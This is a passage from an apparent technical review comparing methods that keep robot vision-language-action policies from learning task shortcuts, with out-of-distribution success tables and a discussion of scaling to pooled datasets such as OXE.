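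During fine-tuning, an extra loss compares the mask with the policy's attention over the image. If $\bar a_i$ is the average attention to image region $i$ and $w_i$ is the mask's value there, the loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_i\left(\frac{\bar a_i}{\sum_j \bar a_j} - \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)^2.$$

The method removes any part of this loss's gradient that conflicts with the gradient of the ordinary action loss. The mask network is needed only during training.

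Sun and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, adding three to five irrelevant objects to the tabletop in the OOD condition. The results table shows averages across four of the tasks, which involve stacking blocks, making coffee, threading and fitting a square part.

| Model | OOD success, ordinary fine-tuning | OOD success, with masks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 36% | 59% |
| SmolVLA | 45% | 74% |
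| π0.5 | 54% | 81% |
| Motus | 64% | 85% |

These gains are large, and in-distribution success on these tasks stayed the same or rose. But the added objects did not indicate a different task, so this tests distraction rather than a shortcut between tasks. After training, the policy's attention also matched human-made masks more closely in the OOD scenes, with an overlap score of 0.92 instead of 0.16. The loss therefore directed attention as intended, but the failed attention penalty in π0 showed that attention in the right place doesn't guarantee the right choice of task.

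Masks should work best against cues in the background. They can't hide the camera angle, because the robot and the target object also reveal it. If each training scene has only one task, the policy can learn where to look from the scene without using the instruction.

The least selective option is to remove an entire input. Many policies receive the robot's position readings, known as proprioception, along with the images. If each laboratory starts its demonstrations from a different arm pose, a policy can identify the task from these readings. Gerigk and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing inputs prone to shortcuts improved generalisation, but they warn that other tasks may need the removed information. A more selective method, AC-VLA, hides the wrist camera's image only while the gripper is closed.

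### How the methods compare

The methods differ in what they demand from the team and from the robot.

| Method | Needed for training | Extra cost when the robot runs | Evidence about attempts at the wrong task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scrubbing | Task labels, a trainable vision network or adapter, a tuned weight | Negligible | Crossed trials with two tasks |
| DILL | Augmented recordings and two video networks | 0.3 milliseconds | Crossed trials with ten tasks |
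| LangForce | Two arrangements of each example | None from the second arrangement | Success rates only |
| APT | Two-stage pretraining of the action expert | None from the two-stage training | Success rates only |
| Guidance, same policy | Nothing | 1.6 times the computing time | New instructions in old scenes |
| Guidance, second model | A model trained without instructions | 1.7 times the time, 1.9 times the memory | New instructions in old scenes |
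| Attention masks | A mask network trained on annotated frames | None | Success rates only |

Task scrubbing and DILL have the most direct evidence, because both research groups crossed tasks with viewpoints and recorded which task the robot attempted. π0 with scrubbing reached 48% OOD success and DILL reached 58%, but these scores don't show which method is better, because the DILL experiments used a different model, ten tasks instead of two, other viewpoints and a large amount of additional pretraining. Neither group tested the other's method.

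The choice between these methods depends partly on what a team knows about its data. DILL removes only the kinds of variation included in the augmentation. Kim and colleagues note that it may miss correlations with the arrangement of objects, the phrasing of instructions or the demonstrator's habits. Scrubbing needs no list of suspected cues, but it also acts on visual features the robot needs. The LIBERO-PRO results allow a direct comparison only among π0.5, LangForce and APT, while guidance and attention masks were evaluated with other tests.

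### Whether any method works on a full pool

None of the experiments above shows that a method removes shortcuts from a policy trained on a full pool such as OXE. *LangForce* comes closest in scale. It first trained its real-robot model on 20 OXE sub-datasets with about 255,000 episodes, then fine-tuned and tested it on simple tasks in its own setting. DILL's pretraining included about 140,000 episodes from Bridge and the RT-1 data, but its crossed tests used small datasets that Kim and colleagues had arranged to contain a shortcut.

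Scaling task scrubbing beyond two tasks would raise new problems. The 27 OXE sub-datasets that Xing and colleagues analysed contain over 182,000 differently worded instructions, so a team would have to group them before training a classifier. It could instead train the classifier to predict the sub-dataset, whose label is always available. In the mixture model, if the sub-dataset can't be predicted from the scene, the task can't be either. But sub-datasets also differ in the objects they contain, so this scrubbing could remove information the policy needs to distinguish objects, such as a drawer from a cup.

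A first test on pooled data could be run without a new dataset. *LangForce* trained on Bridge and the RT-1 data, the two sources in the example of the spoon and the coke can. In its published SIMPLER results, the baseline already succeeded in 87.5% of trials at putting a spoon on a towel in the matching Bridge setting, and the full method succeeded in 89.6%. Giving both models the same instruction in an RT-1 setting, with a spoon, a towel and a coke can on the table, would show whether the new objective changes which object the arm reaches for.
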